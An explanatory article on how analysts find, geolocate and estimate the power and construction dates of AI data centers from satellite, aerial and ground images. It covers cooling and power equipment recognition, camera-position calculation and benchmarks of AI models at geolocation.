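# Locating and dating AI data-center construction from satellite and ground images

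## What the images show, and who studies them

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. The companies that build them publish little that outsiders can check. Their announcements may leave out the address, give a hoped-for opening date, or count power that the site will not have for years. Researchers, journalists and commercial analysts have therefore begun to study the sites using satellite images, aerial photographs and pictures from the ground.

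Much of their method comes from investigators of armed conflict, who often work with pictures of uncertain origin. Geolocation means working out where a picture was taken or where the thing it shows is. Chronolocation means using what a picture shows, such as shadows or the state of a building, to work out when it was taken. The BBC's *Anatomy of a Killing* (2018) used both on a video of soldiers shooting two women and two children, which Cameroon's government had called fake. The reporters matched a mountain ridge in the background to a spot near the town of Zelevet in northern Cameroon. They then narrowed the date to between March 20 and April 5, 2015, by comparing buildings in the video with dated satellite images and working out the sun's angle from a soldier's shadow.

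Data centers are in some ways easier to study. They are very large, they don't move, and they take months or years to build, so an analyst can usually find several images of the same site. But the images don't show the computers, which are under a roof.

### The parts of a site

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, or about 3.5 square kilometers, and had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The largest roofs on such a site cover the data halls, which hold the computers in rows of tall cabinets called racks. These roofs are usually flat and pale. Offices are much smaller and tend to stand near the gate or the parking lot. A data hall alone looks much like a warehouse, so analysts recognize it mainly by the machinery around it.

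Most of that machinery is for cooling. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. One rack of 72 Nvidia chips, just over two meters tall, draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. The chips overheat and slow down if the heat doesn't leave the building as fast as they produce it.

In a modern AI data center, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it toward the outdoors. Two kinds of equipment commonly release that heat outside. A cooling tower does so by evaporating water, and from above it looks like a block with a few large fans. An air-cooled chiller is refrigeration equipment that releases heat to the air, and it looks like a long box with many small fans. The halls at Abilene have rows of these chillers, each with 24 fans. Both kinds of equipment need open air, which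 makes cooling the most useful thing to look for. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at the nonprofit Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his group wants to know a site's power first, and that the cooling equipment is a good clue to it.

Backup generators, most of them diesel, stand in rows close to the halls and take over when the main supply fails. Plans for one site in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238. A substation lowers grid electricity to a voltage the site can use. American substations are mostly open yards of gray gravel or concrete, while those in China and the United Arab Emirates often have a roof. Some sites also have gas turbines, either because the grid connection is late or because the owner wants its own power plant. Abilene started on its own gas turbines before drawing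 more heavily on the grid.

Not every site has the full set. A power plant may be many kilometers away, and Amazon's standard data-center building has no obvious fans on the outside, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

### Three power terms

Analysts use more than one power figure to describe the size of a data center. IT power is the electrical power the computing equipment can draw, in megawatts (MW). Facility power is the power the whole site can draw, including cooling and losses. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness at full load) is facility power divided by IT power. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 has a facility power of 140 MW.

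Epoch AI has worked out how power is divided at a site with Nvidia's GB200 systems. For every 100 watts the AI chips use, the servers use 153 watts, including the chips' share. Network switches and management computers bring the IT total to about 174 watts, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses bring the facility total to about 244. The chips therefore account for roughly two-fifths of the site's power at full load.

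The PUE that companies publish is normally an average over a year. Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE is higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

Facility power and IT power are easy to confuse. When Epoch AI's database was new, 404 Media quoted its figure of 691 MW for Prometheus, Meta's site under construction in Ohio. Epoch AI now gives 676 MW. The site almost certainly hasn't shrunk, because the database first reported facility power and now leads with IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 676 MW of IT power would mean about 811 MW for the whole site.

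Both figures are also capacities, meaning the most power a site can draw, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of that. By Epoch AI's latest count, the 99 sites in its database have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. New York City's peak demand, for comparison, is 11 gigawatts. The largest site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had ranked it second, at about 946 megawatts, so any such ranking needs a date.

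Analysts measure a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same 8-bit performance, because megawatts measure only power. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene, but Epoch AI credits it with 818,000 H100e against Abilene's 1,019,000 because the two sites run different chips.

### The kinds of imagery

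Most of the images in this work are electro-optical, which means satellites make them from reflected sunlight. They look like photographs taken from above. Their resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so at 30 cm resolution, a pixel covers 30 cm by 30 cm.

The resolution an analyst needs depends on the size of the object. The cooling towers at one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, have fans 5.5 meters across. At 30 cm resolution, each fan is about 18 pixels wide, so an analyst can count the fans. Free images from Sentinel-2, a European group of satellites, have a resolution of 10 meters, so a fan is smaller than one pixel. A hall with a footprint of 100,000 square meters still fills about a thousand of those pixels, enough to see whether it has a roof.

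The table's Sentinel-2 figures come from eoPortal, a reference site on satellite missions, and its radar figures come from the August 2025 price list of the image seller SkyFi (2025). The commercial and thermal figures come from Christina Krawec, a trained imagery analyst, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

| Kind of imagery | Resolution | How often it covers a site | Cost |
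|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 satellites | 10 m | Every 5 days; a cloud-free view typically every 15 to 30 days over Europe and Africa | Free |
| Commercial electro-optical satellites | 30 to 50 cm for the sharper pictures | Irregularly, or on order | About $15 to several hundred dollars per km² |
| Aircraft and drones | Can be finer than 30 cm | When somebody flies | Depends on the flight |
| Thermal satellite (HotSat-2) | Up to 3.5 m | On order | Commercial |
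| Radar satellites (ICEYE) | 50 cm to 15 m | On order, at night and through cloud too | $450 for most existing scenes; about $1,050 to $3,675 for a new one |

Commercial pictures cost more than their prices per square kilometer suggest, because sellers set a minimum order. *Apollo Mapping*, the investigative group Bellingcat's guide to one reseller, puts the usual minimum at 25 square kilometers, about seven times the area of the Abilene site. Chinese Jilin-1 pictures at 70 cm cost around $6 per square kilometer from that reseller, or around $150 for the smallest order. Krawec gives $15 per square kilometer as the low end, which would make the same order $375, and she reports that a recent sharp image can cost several thousand dollars. Google Earth's sharp pictures are free, but users cannot choose the dates.

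As a result, even a well-funded research project has few sharp images of any one site. Epoch AI's entry for Google's Omaha site lists five, the latest from May 13, 2026. Analysts fill the gaps with Sentinel-2 images, and the time between images limits the precision of the construction dates they publish.

Thermal imagery records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so it can help show whether equipment is running. HotSat-2, which SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, should distinguish a warm building from a cold one, though a 5.5-meter fan would cover less than two of its pixels. A drone can carry a thermal camera much closer. Radar satellites send out their own pulses, so they don't need sunlight or a clear sky. Krawec leaves thermal and radar satellites to future research, and public work on data centers currently relies mostly on ordinary daylight images. Ground photographs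 and video show what a view from above misses, such as the side of a building or the equipment under an overhang.

### Who does this work, and for what

Epoch AI runs the main public database, which opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) named the public, researchers, policymakers and investors as its intended users. Denain argued for it on the grounds that insiders have proprietary data and most other people in the debate about AI do not. The staff combine satellite pictures with building permits, air-quality permits and company statements. They estimate that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide because nobody outside the industry knows the total well enough to say how much is missing.

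Krawec's report for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, has the narrower aim of establishing what electro-optical imagery can show about a data center. Krawec tries the method on a site under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and on the first Colossus site in Memphis. Krawec had earlier helped annotate Epoch AI's satellite pictures, including those of Colossus, so agreement between the two about that site is not independent confirmation. In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz said that the number and type of chips and the power they use are hard to determine from satellite pictures. In response, Krawec grants that imagery cannot show the chips but defends its use for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity.

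Other trackers sell what they find. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, offers technology companies, energy companies and investors a model of the data-center industry that relies partly on satellite images. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) is for people who invest in, supply or build data centers. A late building affects these customers financially because tenants start paying later and suppliers book their sales later.

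Newspapers buy or borrow the same data, and the results do not always agree. In spring 2026, Bloomberg reported figures from the research firm Sightline Climate showing that only about 5 of the roughly 12 gigawatts due to open in the United States that year were under construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) replied for SemiAnalysis, in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that. They used software trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images to recognize construction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, the Financial Times used SynMax's satellite data to estimate that major projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others would finish more than three months late, which the companies denied.

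These claims conflict less than they appear to in headlines. SemiAnalysis accepts that some sites are late and has published delays of its own. It disputes the Sightline figure mostly over which projects belong in the count, since a campus that has only been announced in a press release was never going to open in 2026. But SemiAnalysis reserves its full dataset for paying clients, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement by comparing the two lists building by building.

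Residents near xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis have used images to find out how many gas turbines the company was running, which didn't require estimating what the computers inside were doing. By Krawec's account, permits allowed 15 turbines. Photographs from a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center in spring 2025 showed 35. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October 19 showed 12.

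Some researchers think satellite images could help governments check on each other if they one day agree to limit or report their AI computing. Krawec proposes imagery as one layer of such checking and points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already has a team that studies satellite images for nuclear safeguards. Inspection would be much more demanding than journalism, because a reporter needs to be right about one site, while an inspector also needs some confidence that no other sites have been missed. Epoch AI stresses how hard it is to hide large cooling equipment, but Krawec doubts that analysts can find data centers without a lead to the location. Both may be right, since a site can be hard to disguise and still go unnoticed until somebody looks in the right place.

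Whoever the client is, the analyst tries to establish where the site is, when each part of it was built, whether it is running, and how much computing it holds. A good picture can sometimes show the location and construction dates directly, since the buildings stand in the open. Whether the site is running and how much computing it holds depend on what happens under the roof, so the analyst has to infer them from the equipment outside.

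## Finding a site and fixing its position

Most searches begin with written sources. Epoch AI takes its leads from company announcements, news reports, social media, other people's databases and its own earlier list of computing clusters. A firm called Aterio had reported the Goodnight data center, and the New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's buildings in Mississippi. Epoch AI's staff also came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

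A lead may give a street address or only a county, and may omit the owner's name. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* reports that companies often work through holding companies for as long as they can, and gives Meta's Wildcat LLC as an example. A search of county records for "Meta" would miss that project.

Permits help identify a site because they describe the land and machinery, whatever name the applicant uses. An American data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute. The application often includes the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings, and sometimes blueprints. Epoch AI's staff use AI tools to find the right local database and search it. But local governments differ in what they put online, and rules vary more outside the United States.

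### From a county to a building

If records identify only the county where a site is located, the analyst has to search the whole county, starting with free images from Google Earth or Sentinel-2. High-resolution commercial satellite images are expensive over such a large area. Madison County, Mississippi, covers about 1,900 square kilometers, so images of all of it would cost about $28,500 even at $15 per square kilometer, the low end of commercial prices.

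A data center first appears in satellite images as cleared ground. Half a square kilometer of bare soil fills 5,000 of Sentinel-2's pixels. In February 2026, the Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* introduced the public to free software for this kind of search. The center's sample settings are for a county in North Carolina. For a square of land 6 kilometers on a side, the program fetches an image with little cloud from a 30-day window and another from a year earlier. Comparing the same season in both years keeps the normal crop cycle from looking like construction. Madison County would take more than fifty such squares.

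Bare soil can also mean a housing estate, a quarry, a solar farm or a warehouse, so the analyst needs to look more closely at each patch. Epoch AI's staff, for example, knew from a news report that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County. They saw a large area of freshly cleared land in Google Earth, zoomed in, and found buildings that could be data centers. They compared these with a sharper image of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, and the design matched.

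That comparison was good evidence because it combined the building's match to Amazon's standard design with a newspaper's report that Amazon was in this county. Either fact alone would have been weak, since Amazon has used the design in many places and many counties have large new buildings. The match still depends on the Indiana identification being right, and it shows only whose design the building follows, not who rents the computers inside.

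The last step is to record the site's coordinates. Krawec's report for the Federation of American Scientists gives 32°35′46.34″ N, 90°5′40.50″ W for the Madison site, beside an image from October 4, 2025, that outlines the backup generators. A hundredth of a second of latitude is about 30 centimeters on the ground, much finer than finding a campus requires. Noting which object the point marks is more useful than that precision, because one pair of coordinates can stand for halls several kilometers apart. Epoch AI, for example, counts buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or operator and stand near each other, with 10 kilometers as a rule of thumb.

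Addresses cause a related error. Mapping software often places an address on the road, which at a large campus may be far from any data hall. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) started from a commercial list of 675 American sites and placed each point on the roof or in the middle of the land parcel. They matched the points to building outlines from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map, and then checked pictures of each place to see whether the building could reasonably be a data center. They ended with 403 facilities for which they had complete floor areas. The outlines dated from March 2024, so they exclude any building that went up later. For new construction, an analyst has to draw the outline by hand from a recent image.

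### Data center, warehouse or factory

A data hall can look like a warehouse from above, so Krawec checks along the building's edges. A big building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. To confirm a data center, Epoch AI looks for the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation.

Cooling towers, substations and generators are stronger evidence of a data center together than separately, because each is common at other sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a federal survey in which 43 percent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters had a cooling tower. A factory may well have a cooling tower and its own substation, but it is less likely to have dozens of identical generators, because few factories need to keep their whole load running through a power cut.

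Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, so the Madison County site was identified by its repeated building design rather than by cooling equipment, as it would have been elsewhere.

Telling an AI data center from an ordinary one is harder, because both have cooling, generators and a substation. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses a statistical model based on recorded facts about each facility instead of images. The model is trained on facilities with public evidence of AI hardware or AI work, then used to find similar infrastructure among the rest. Training treats the rest as unlabeled, because a facility may be used for AI even if its owner hasn't said so. This is a sensible way to rank candidates, though the model will tend to favor sites that resemble those whose owners have talked about them.

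### Matching a picture from the ground

Sometimes the lead is a construction worker's photograph or drone footage shot along the fence, with a caption that names a company but no place. The analyst then has to match a view from the side to one from above, as the BBC's reporters did with a mountain ridge in Cameroon. Data centers tend to stand on flat land, so the match usually depends on built objects.

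The analyst first lists things in the picture that don't move, such as substations, water towers, transmission pylons, road junctions and the corners of finished buildings, leaving out cranes, trucks, site cabins and heaps of soil. The analyst then sketches the listed objects as they would look from above, using their order from left to right and placing any object that partly hides another closer to the camera. The sketch will be wrong about distances, but it can be compared with satellite images of each possible site.

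In an invented example, a photograph shows, from left to right, a tall mast in a substation, the near end of a row of generators, and a water tower. The company has three campuses with the same halls. The analyst rejects one because it has no water tower nearby, provided the overhead image is recent enough that it would show one. At the second, the water tower stands on a straight line between the mast and the end of the generator row, so it would appear between them from any position beside that line. The analyst rejects that campus too. At the third, the mast is 200 meters west of the end of the generator row and the tower is 300 meters east of it, all on one line. The order in the photograph fits a camera south of that line, looking north.

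The angles between the three objects fix the camera's position more exactly. Suppose the photograph is 4,000 pixels wide, nobody has cropped it, and the lens takes in about 67 degrees from side to side. Its focal length, expressed in pixels, is then 3,000 (half the width divided by the tangent of half the viewing angle). For an object at a given distance from the center of the picture:

angle from center = arctan(pixels from center ÷ 3,000)

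The mast is 1,399 pixels left of center, or 25 degrees. The end of the generator row is 262 pixels left, or 5 degrees, and the water tower is 1,399 pixels right, or 25 degrees. As seen from the camera, the mast and the end of the generator row are therefore 20 degrees apart, and the end of the row and the tower are 30 degrees apart.

If two objects appear a certain angle apart, the viewer must be on an arc of a circle that passes through both. The circle's radius is the distance between the objects divided by twice the sine of the angle. Each pair of objects gives one circle.

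| Pair of objects | Distance apart | Angle at the camera | Radius of circle | Center of circle, from the end of the generator row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mast and generators | 200 m | 20° | 292 m | 100 m west, 275 m south |
| Generators and water tower | 300 m | 30° | 300 m | 150 m east, 260 m south |

Both circles pass through the end of the generator row, and they cross at only one other point, 32 meters east and 536 meters south of that end, which is where the camera was. Two angles are enough because the position has only two unknowns, its distances east and south.

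The analyst should next check whether someone could have stood at the calculated position. If it falls in the middle of a reservoir, for example, there is an error somewhere. A sightline gives a separate check. Suppose the photograph shows the water tower directly behind the corner of a low office building. On the satellite image, a straight line from the tower through that corner should run to the calculated camera position. In this example it does if the corner is 166 meters east and 268 meters south of the end of the row. This check doesn't require knowing anything about the lens, so it also works on cropped photographs. Two sightlines that cross at a good angle can locate the camera without trigonometry.

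An error of one degree in the 20-degree angle would move the calculated position about 34 meters, and the same error in the 30-degree angle would move it about 24 meters. A degree is more than 50 pixels in this photograph, and a careful person can measure much more precisely than that, so the actual error should be smaller. An unnoticed crop is a more serious problem, because the middle of the picture is then no longer the middle of the lens's view, which makes every calculated angle wrong. The method also fails if the camera is on the circle that passes through all three objects, because the two circles are then the same. That can't happen here because the objects are in a straight line, but it is worth checking for in other layouts.

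With drone video, the camera's height and tilt are also unknown. The simple formula doesn't work when the camera is tilted, so software has to solve for the camera's position and direction together. Three known points can leave as many as four solutions, so analysts use more. Video also shows the same objects from many positions. As the drone moves, near objects shift across far ones, and each time two line up, analysts get another sightline. They can also estimate the drone's height from the horizon, which on flat ground crosses every object at roughly the camera's level. If the horizon crosses a 45-meter water tower two-thirds of the way up, the drone was flying at about 30 meters.

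### Repeated designs and changing ground

Matching a photograph to a site is harder for data centers than for most buildings because companies reuse good designs, often with the same halls, generator rows and spacing. Guidi and colleagues found standard designs useful for confirming that a building was a large data center, and Epoch AI found them useful in Madison County. But when a photograph's origin is unknown, even a perfect match between the halls is weak evidence of where it was taken. Every campus of that design would match equally well, and so might several identical halls on one campus.

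The analyst can avoid this problem by relying on things the company didn't design, which is why the water tower was the most useful clue in the example above. A bend in a public road, a neighbor's barn or the route of an older power line works just as well. If shadows or the sun show which way the camera faced, the analyst can also rule out a campus where an identical row of generators runs at a different angle to north.

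The other difficulty is that the site changes from week to week. A photograph may show six generators where the latest satellite image has twenty, because the photograph is older. Google Earth's sharp pictures can be many months old, so the satellite image may also be the older of the two. An analyst who treats each difference as a contradiction will reject the right site. It's safer to check whether construction between the two dates could explain the difference. Contractors add generators and cover steel frames with roofs, but they rarely move a substation, and the town's water tower stays where it was.

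The analyst therefore has to work out a photograph's place and date together. They use the older surroundings to find a likely location, look for the satellite image closest to the photograph's supposed date, and check whether the buildings are at the same stage of construction in both. If the satellite image was taken weeks before or after that date, the analyst should give more weight to the surroundings than to the construction.

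### AI models at geolocation

General-purpose AI models can now guess where an ordinary photograph was taken, and their best guesses come close to those of expert players of GeoGuessr, an online game of identifying places from Google Street View. In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in November 2026 on 282 tasks, including 42 rounds from the game's world championships. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the championship rounds, averaging 4,352, equivalent to missing by 207 kilometers every time. The better of the two human finalists in each round averaged 4,770, equivalent to 70 kilometers. Taking the better of two guesses raises the human average, but the players had only a minute per round, while the models had up to 40 steps.

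An error of 70 kilometers is too large for finding a building, though it is impressive for locating a random road somewhere in the world. Under the scoring formula Mao and colleagues use, a guess that is one kilometer off loses only about three points out of 5,000. A data-center search needs more precision than that, because one kilometer can separate Meta's halls from Microsoft's.

In another part of the test, which is closer to an analyst's work, the models had to name the street, city, state or country, and the best scored 62.5 percent. The five strongest models at this task named the right country in 81 to 89 percent of cases but the right street in only 27 to 45 percent. The models did worse at finding, reading or counting objects near the starting point, where none exceeded 35 percent. Mao and colleagues examined the failures of four models and found that most involved poor navigation,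 such as a model losing track of where it had already looked. Less often, the models misread the scene.

Results for still photographs are similar. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared four systems on a standard set of about 3,000 photographs. GPT-5.2 did best, placing 33 percent within 10 kilometers of their true location. On another set, EarthWhere, the system the paper introduces did best, at 19 percent.

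Language models also make confident errors. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network reprinted from Bellingcat, describes an August 2025 trial using Bellingcat staff's holiday photographs. One showed a Ferris wheel behind the dunes at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Many models chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, though that one stands on a pier. GPT-5's stronger versions chose a beach in France, and only Google's AI Mode named the right town. The models that chose Scheveningen matched a striking object that exists in more than one place and failed to account for its surroundings. Those models are old now, but this is the mistake to watch for when locating data centers.

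Models may also be better at identifying a location than at justifying the answer. Georgia Tech researchers worked with the reigning GeoGuessr world champion, Radu Casapu, on a benchmark called GeoRC, and found that models came close to the best players' accuracy but struggled to explain their reasoning. Casapu could explain that he chose Spain over Portugal because of the wide, flat signposts. Investigators need reasons like this because other people can check them. Bellingcat's Eliot Higgins, whom Willison (2025) quotes, compares the models to an electric whisk, which does the same job faster, though the cook still has to check the result.

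A model's guess at a data center's location is best used to suggest a region or a list of candidate sites. An analyst still has to match fixed objects and sightlines. None of these tests used construction sites, where signs and shopfronts are scarce and one campus can look much like another, so the models may do worse on them than they did in the tests.

### Searching without a lead

The methods so far start from a report, a permit or a picture. Without one, a search of a whole country could wrongly flag thousands of similar buildings. OpenStreetMap has more than 64 million building outlines for the United States, and the commercial list that Guidi and colleagues used has 675 large data centers. Suppose a program found all 675 and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 other buildings. It would still raise about 6,400 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in ten would be right. A vague tip is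 valuable mainly because it reduces the number of other buildings the program could flag. In a county with 50,000 buildings, the same program would raise about five false alarms, which a person could check in an afternoon.

A program could discard small buildings first, but many of those left would be hard cases. Estimates of how many data centers exist depend heavily on the smallest size counted. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated with 70 percent confidence that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide were above 10 MW. They put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, note that the count for the larger class is probably too low, and companies have built a great deal since. Bobray Bordelon of Princeton University's library describes a commercial database of more than 13,000 facilities, including ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency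 mines.

Crypto mines are especially hard to distinguish from data centers because they are also full of computers that run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 US mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, nearly twice the 40 MW average for the 403 data centers in Guidi and colleagues' study. A search for large, steady electricity use would therefore find mines as readily as data centers. Analysts can often tell the two apart by the equipment outside if the images are sharp enough to show it.

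Several groups have tried to automate the visual search. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to classify data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. They give no false-alarm rate, without which we can't tell whether the program could search a whole country. They caution that their threshold for reliable detection, about 10 MW or 10,000 H100e, rests on this work alone.

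Searches for other kinds of buildings suggest what a data-center model would misidentify. Earth Genome's *Finding 5 billion chickens with human-in-the-loop AI model tuning via Earth Index* describes a search of Sentinel-2 data for industrial livestock farms, which are long buildings in rows. The first version of the model often mistook solar farms for livestock farms, because its training examples came from aerial pictures taken between 2014 and 2016, when there were few solar farms. It also misidentified isolated big-box stores and stretches of freeway. To correct this, Earth Genome added the mistakes to the training set as negative examples and retrained the model. A data-center model would need the same correction for warehouses and crypto mines, repeated as designs changed.

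A simpler method is to search by example. Google's *Similarity Search with Satellite Embedding Dataset* shows how to mark one grain silo on a map and have the software find places in the same county whose satellite data resemble the silo's. One example often gets results, and a few more reduce false alarms. Epoch AI's staff did something similar by eye in Madison County, using a known Amazon building as the example. They already knew the county from the news report.

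Smaller facilities are harder to find by any of these methods. Below roughly 10 MW, their cooling equipment looks increasingly like that of hospitals, hotels and office buildings, and there are far more such buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection from above gets sharply worse below that size, and that even much larger facilities could escape notice if their owners tried to hide them.

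### How much the search has found

Epoch AI's database gives the best public measure of these methods' coverage. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that the database covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44 percent in September 2026, across 86 sites. By December 3 it had risen to 46 percent.

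These are shares of computing, so they don't give the chance that a particular data center is in the database. That chance is much higher for a very large site than for a small one. The rise since September is much smaller than the uncertainty. The 90 percent interval runs from 30 to 79 percent, so anywhere from about a fifth to 70 percent of the world's AI computing could be missing.

Epoch AI deliberately leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest, though it says that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. Globaia's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites in the September version were Chinese. It attributes this to what open sources can verify and warns against reading it as a measure of Chinese construction.

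Chip sales give a rough idea of what remains to be located. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them when the public database could place only 15 percent of the total at particular sites.

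## Recognizing cooling and power equipment from above

After finding the right buildings, an analyst identifies and counts the machines around them. Krawec's report for the Federation of American Scientists treats 50 cm imagery as sharp enough for most of this equipment, though small fans generally need imagery finer than 30 cm. The table draws mainly on descriptions of typical equipment by Krawec and Epoch AI. Krawec warns that real sites vary a good deal.

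| Equipment | Shape from above | Usual arrangement | Resolution needed | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling tower | Rectangular or square block with a few large, round fan openings | Line or cluster near the hall | 50 cm | Air-cooled condensers |
| Air-cooled chiller | Long box with a grid of small fans | Neat rows beside the hall or on its roof | 50 cm for the box, finer than 30 cm for the fans | Dry coolers; generators, if the fans are blurred |
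| Dry cooler or air-cooled condenser | Bank of fans over metal coils | Much like chillers | As for chillers | Chillers, cooling towers |
| Backup generator | Narrow, pale box with no grid of fans, sometimes with an exhaust stack | Evenly spaced row along the hall | 50 cm | Storage containers, chillers |
| Gas turbine | Larger unit with a round exhaust stack and a square air filter | Rows of units facing the same way | 50 cm | Backup generators |
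| Open substation | Gray yard with steel frames and box-shaped transformers | Near the hall, often with power lines running in | 50 cm | Switchyards, a neighbor's substation |
| Switchyard | Similar yard without transformers | Along power lines | 50 cm | Open substations |
| Enclosed substation | Plain rectangular building, often with cables coming out | Near the hall | 50 cm | Offices, small warehouses |

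### Cooling equipment

At 50 cm resolution, each fan on Google's Omaha cooling towers would still be 11 pixels wide. Fans on an air-cooled chiller are typically a little under a meter across, which is about two pixels at 50 cm and three at 30 cm. An analyst with a 50 cm picture may recognize a row of chillers but be unable to count the fans on each one. In sharper pictures, the fans sometimes look like dark holes in the top of the chiller.

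Dry coolers and air-cooled condensers can look almost the same as chillers from above, because all three have fans and coils on the outside and the parts that distinguish them are hard to see. A chiller contains a compressor, which lets it make water colder than the outdoor air. A dry cooler has no compressor. Its fans move outside air across coils carrying warm water, so the water can't get colder than that air. An air-cooled condenser works in a similar way, but its coils carry refrigerant, which enters as a hot gas and leaves as a liquid. Its compressor is somewhere else, often indoors. If the type isn't clear from the image, the safest label is "dry cooling equipment, type unknown."

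Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors and pass their heat to cooling towers outside, so a site with towers and no visible chillers may still have many indoors. Some sites mix systems, such as Colossus, xAI's first data center in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. An analyst there has to label each group of machines separately.

The most damaging mistake is to confuse dry equipment with cooling towers. Epoch AI's staff did this at Fairwater, Microsoft's data center in Wisconsin. They applied their cooling-tower formula to the machines outside one building and got 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building that size. They later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers. Evaporation lets a tower remove far more heat than dry equipment with the same fan area, so the formula greatly overestimates the capacity of dry equipment. By comparison, miscounting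 one fan in ten would change an estimate by only about a tenth.

The Fairwater result was so large that it was plainly wrong, but a 50 percent overestimate might have looked reasonable. An analyst should therefore check the type of equipment even when the result seems plausible. A photograph from the side can show a cooling tower's wide air openings and the water basin at its base. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video to identify the exact type. Permits can also help. For example, one for the Omaha site lists the water flow of its cooling towers in gallons per minute, a measurement that would not apply to a row of condensers.

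Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, but according to Epoch AI, one can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium AI chips. The cooling system is hard to analyze from above, and Epoch AI's cooling formulas don't cover it.

An analyst can still look for the generators and the substation. In Madison County, the generators stand in rows beside the halls. An air-quality permit normally lists how many generators a site has and the capacity of each. Epoch AI expects the fanless design to become less practical as companies fit more power into the same space. For now, the absence of fans is weak evidence that a building holds no AI chips.

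### Generators and turbines

Backup generators are easy to confuse with shipping containers, since both are long, pale boxes. Krawec found white boxes in an open, unpaved lot south of the parking lot at Colossus and judged them to be mobile containers, probably for storage or construction. Other movable objects were parked in the same lot. Generators normally stand close to the hall at regular intervals, and they stay in the same place from one image to the next. An exhaust stack or its shadow is further evidence of a generator.

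Gas turbines are larger, and at Colossus each has several recognizable parts. In the October 2025 satellite image, Krawec identifies round exhaust stacks with square gray air filters just north of them. White-blue shapes farther north look like mushroom caps and cast curved shadows. This pattern repeats along each row. If every turbine has one stack and one filter, an analyst can check the number of stacks against the number of filters.

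Turbines can run without permanent foundations. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* describes 27 turbines that xAI took to Southaven, Mississippi, in late 2025 and ran while they were still on their delivery trailers. Someone looking at a satellite image could easily have mistaken them for equipment awaiting installation.

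A turbine's purpose is also hard to determine from above. Krawec labels the turbines at Colossus as main power. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that supports the project, describes the 15 permanent ones as "secondary emergency backup." Both descriptions fit the same picture. If the turbines are a backup for the grid, an estimate of the site's power that adds their capacity to that of the substations counts the same demand twice.

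### Substations and switchyards

Unlike a substation, a switchyard sends power from one line to another without changing the voltage. An analyst can tell them apart by looking for transformers, which are large boxes among the thinner metalwork and are generally absent from a switchyard. The steel frames in either kind of yard can look very thin from above, but when the sun is low they cast clear shadows on the pale ground.

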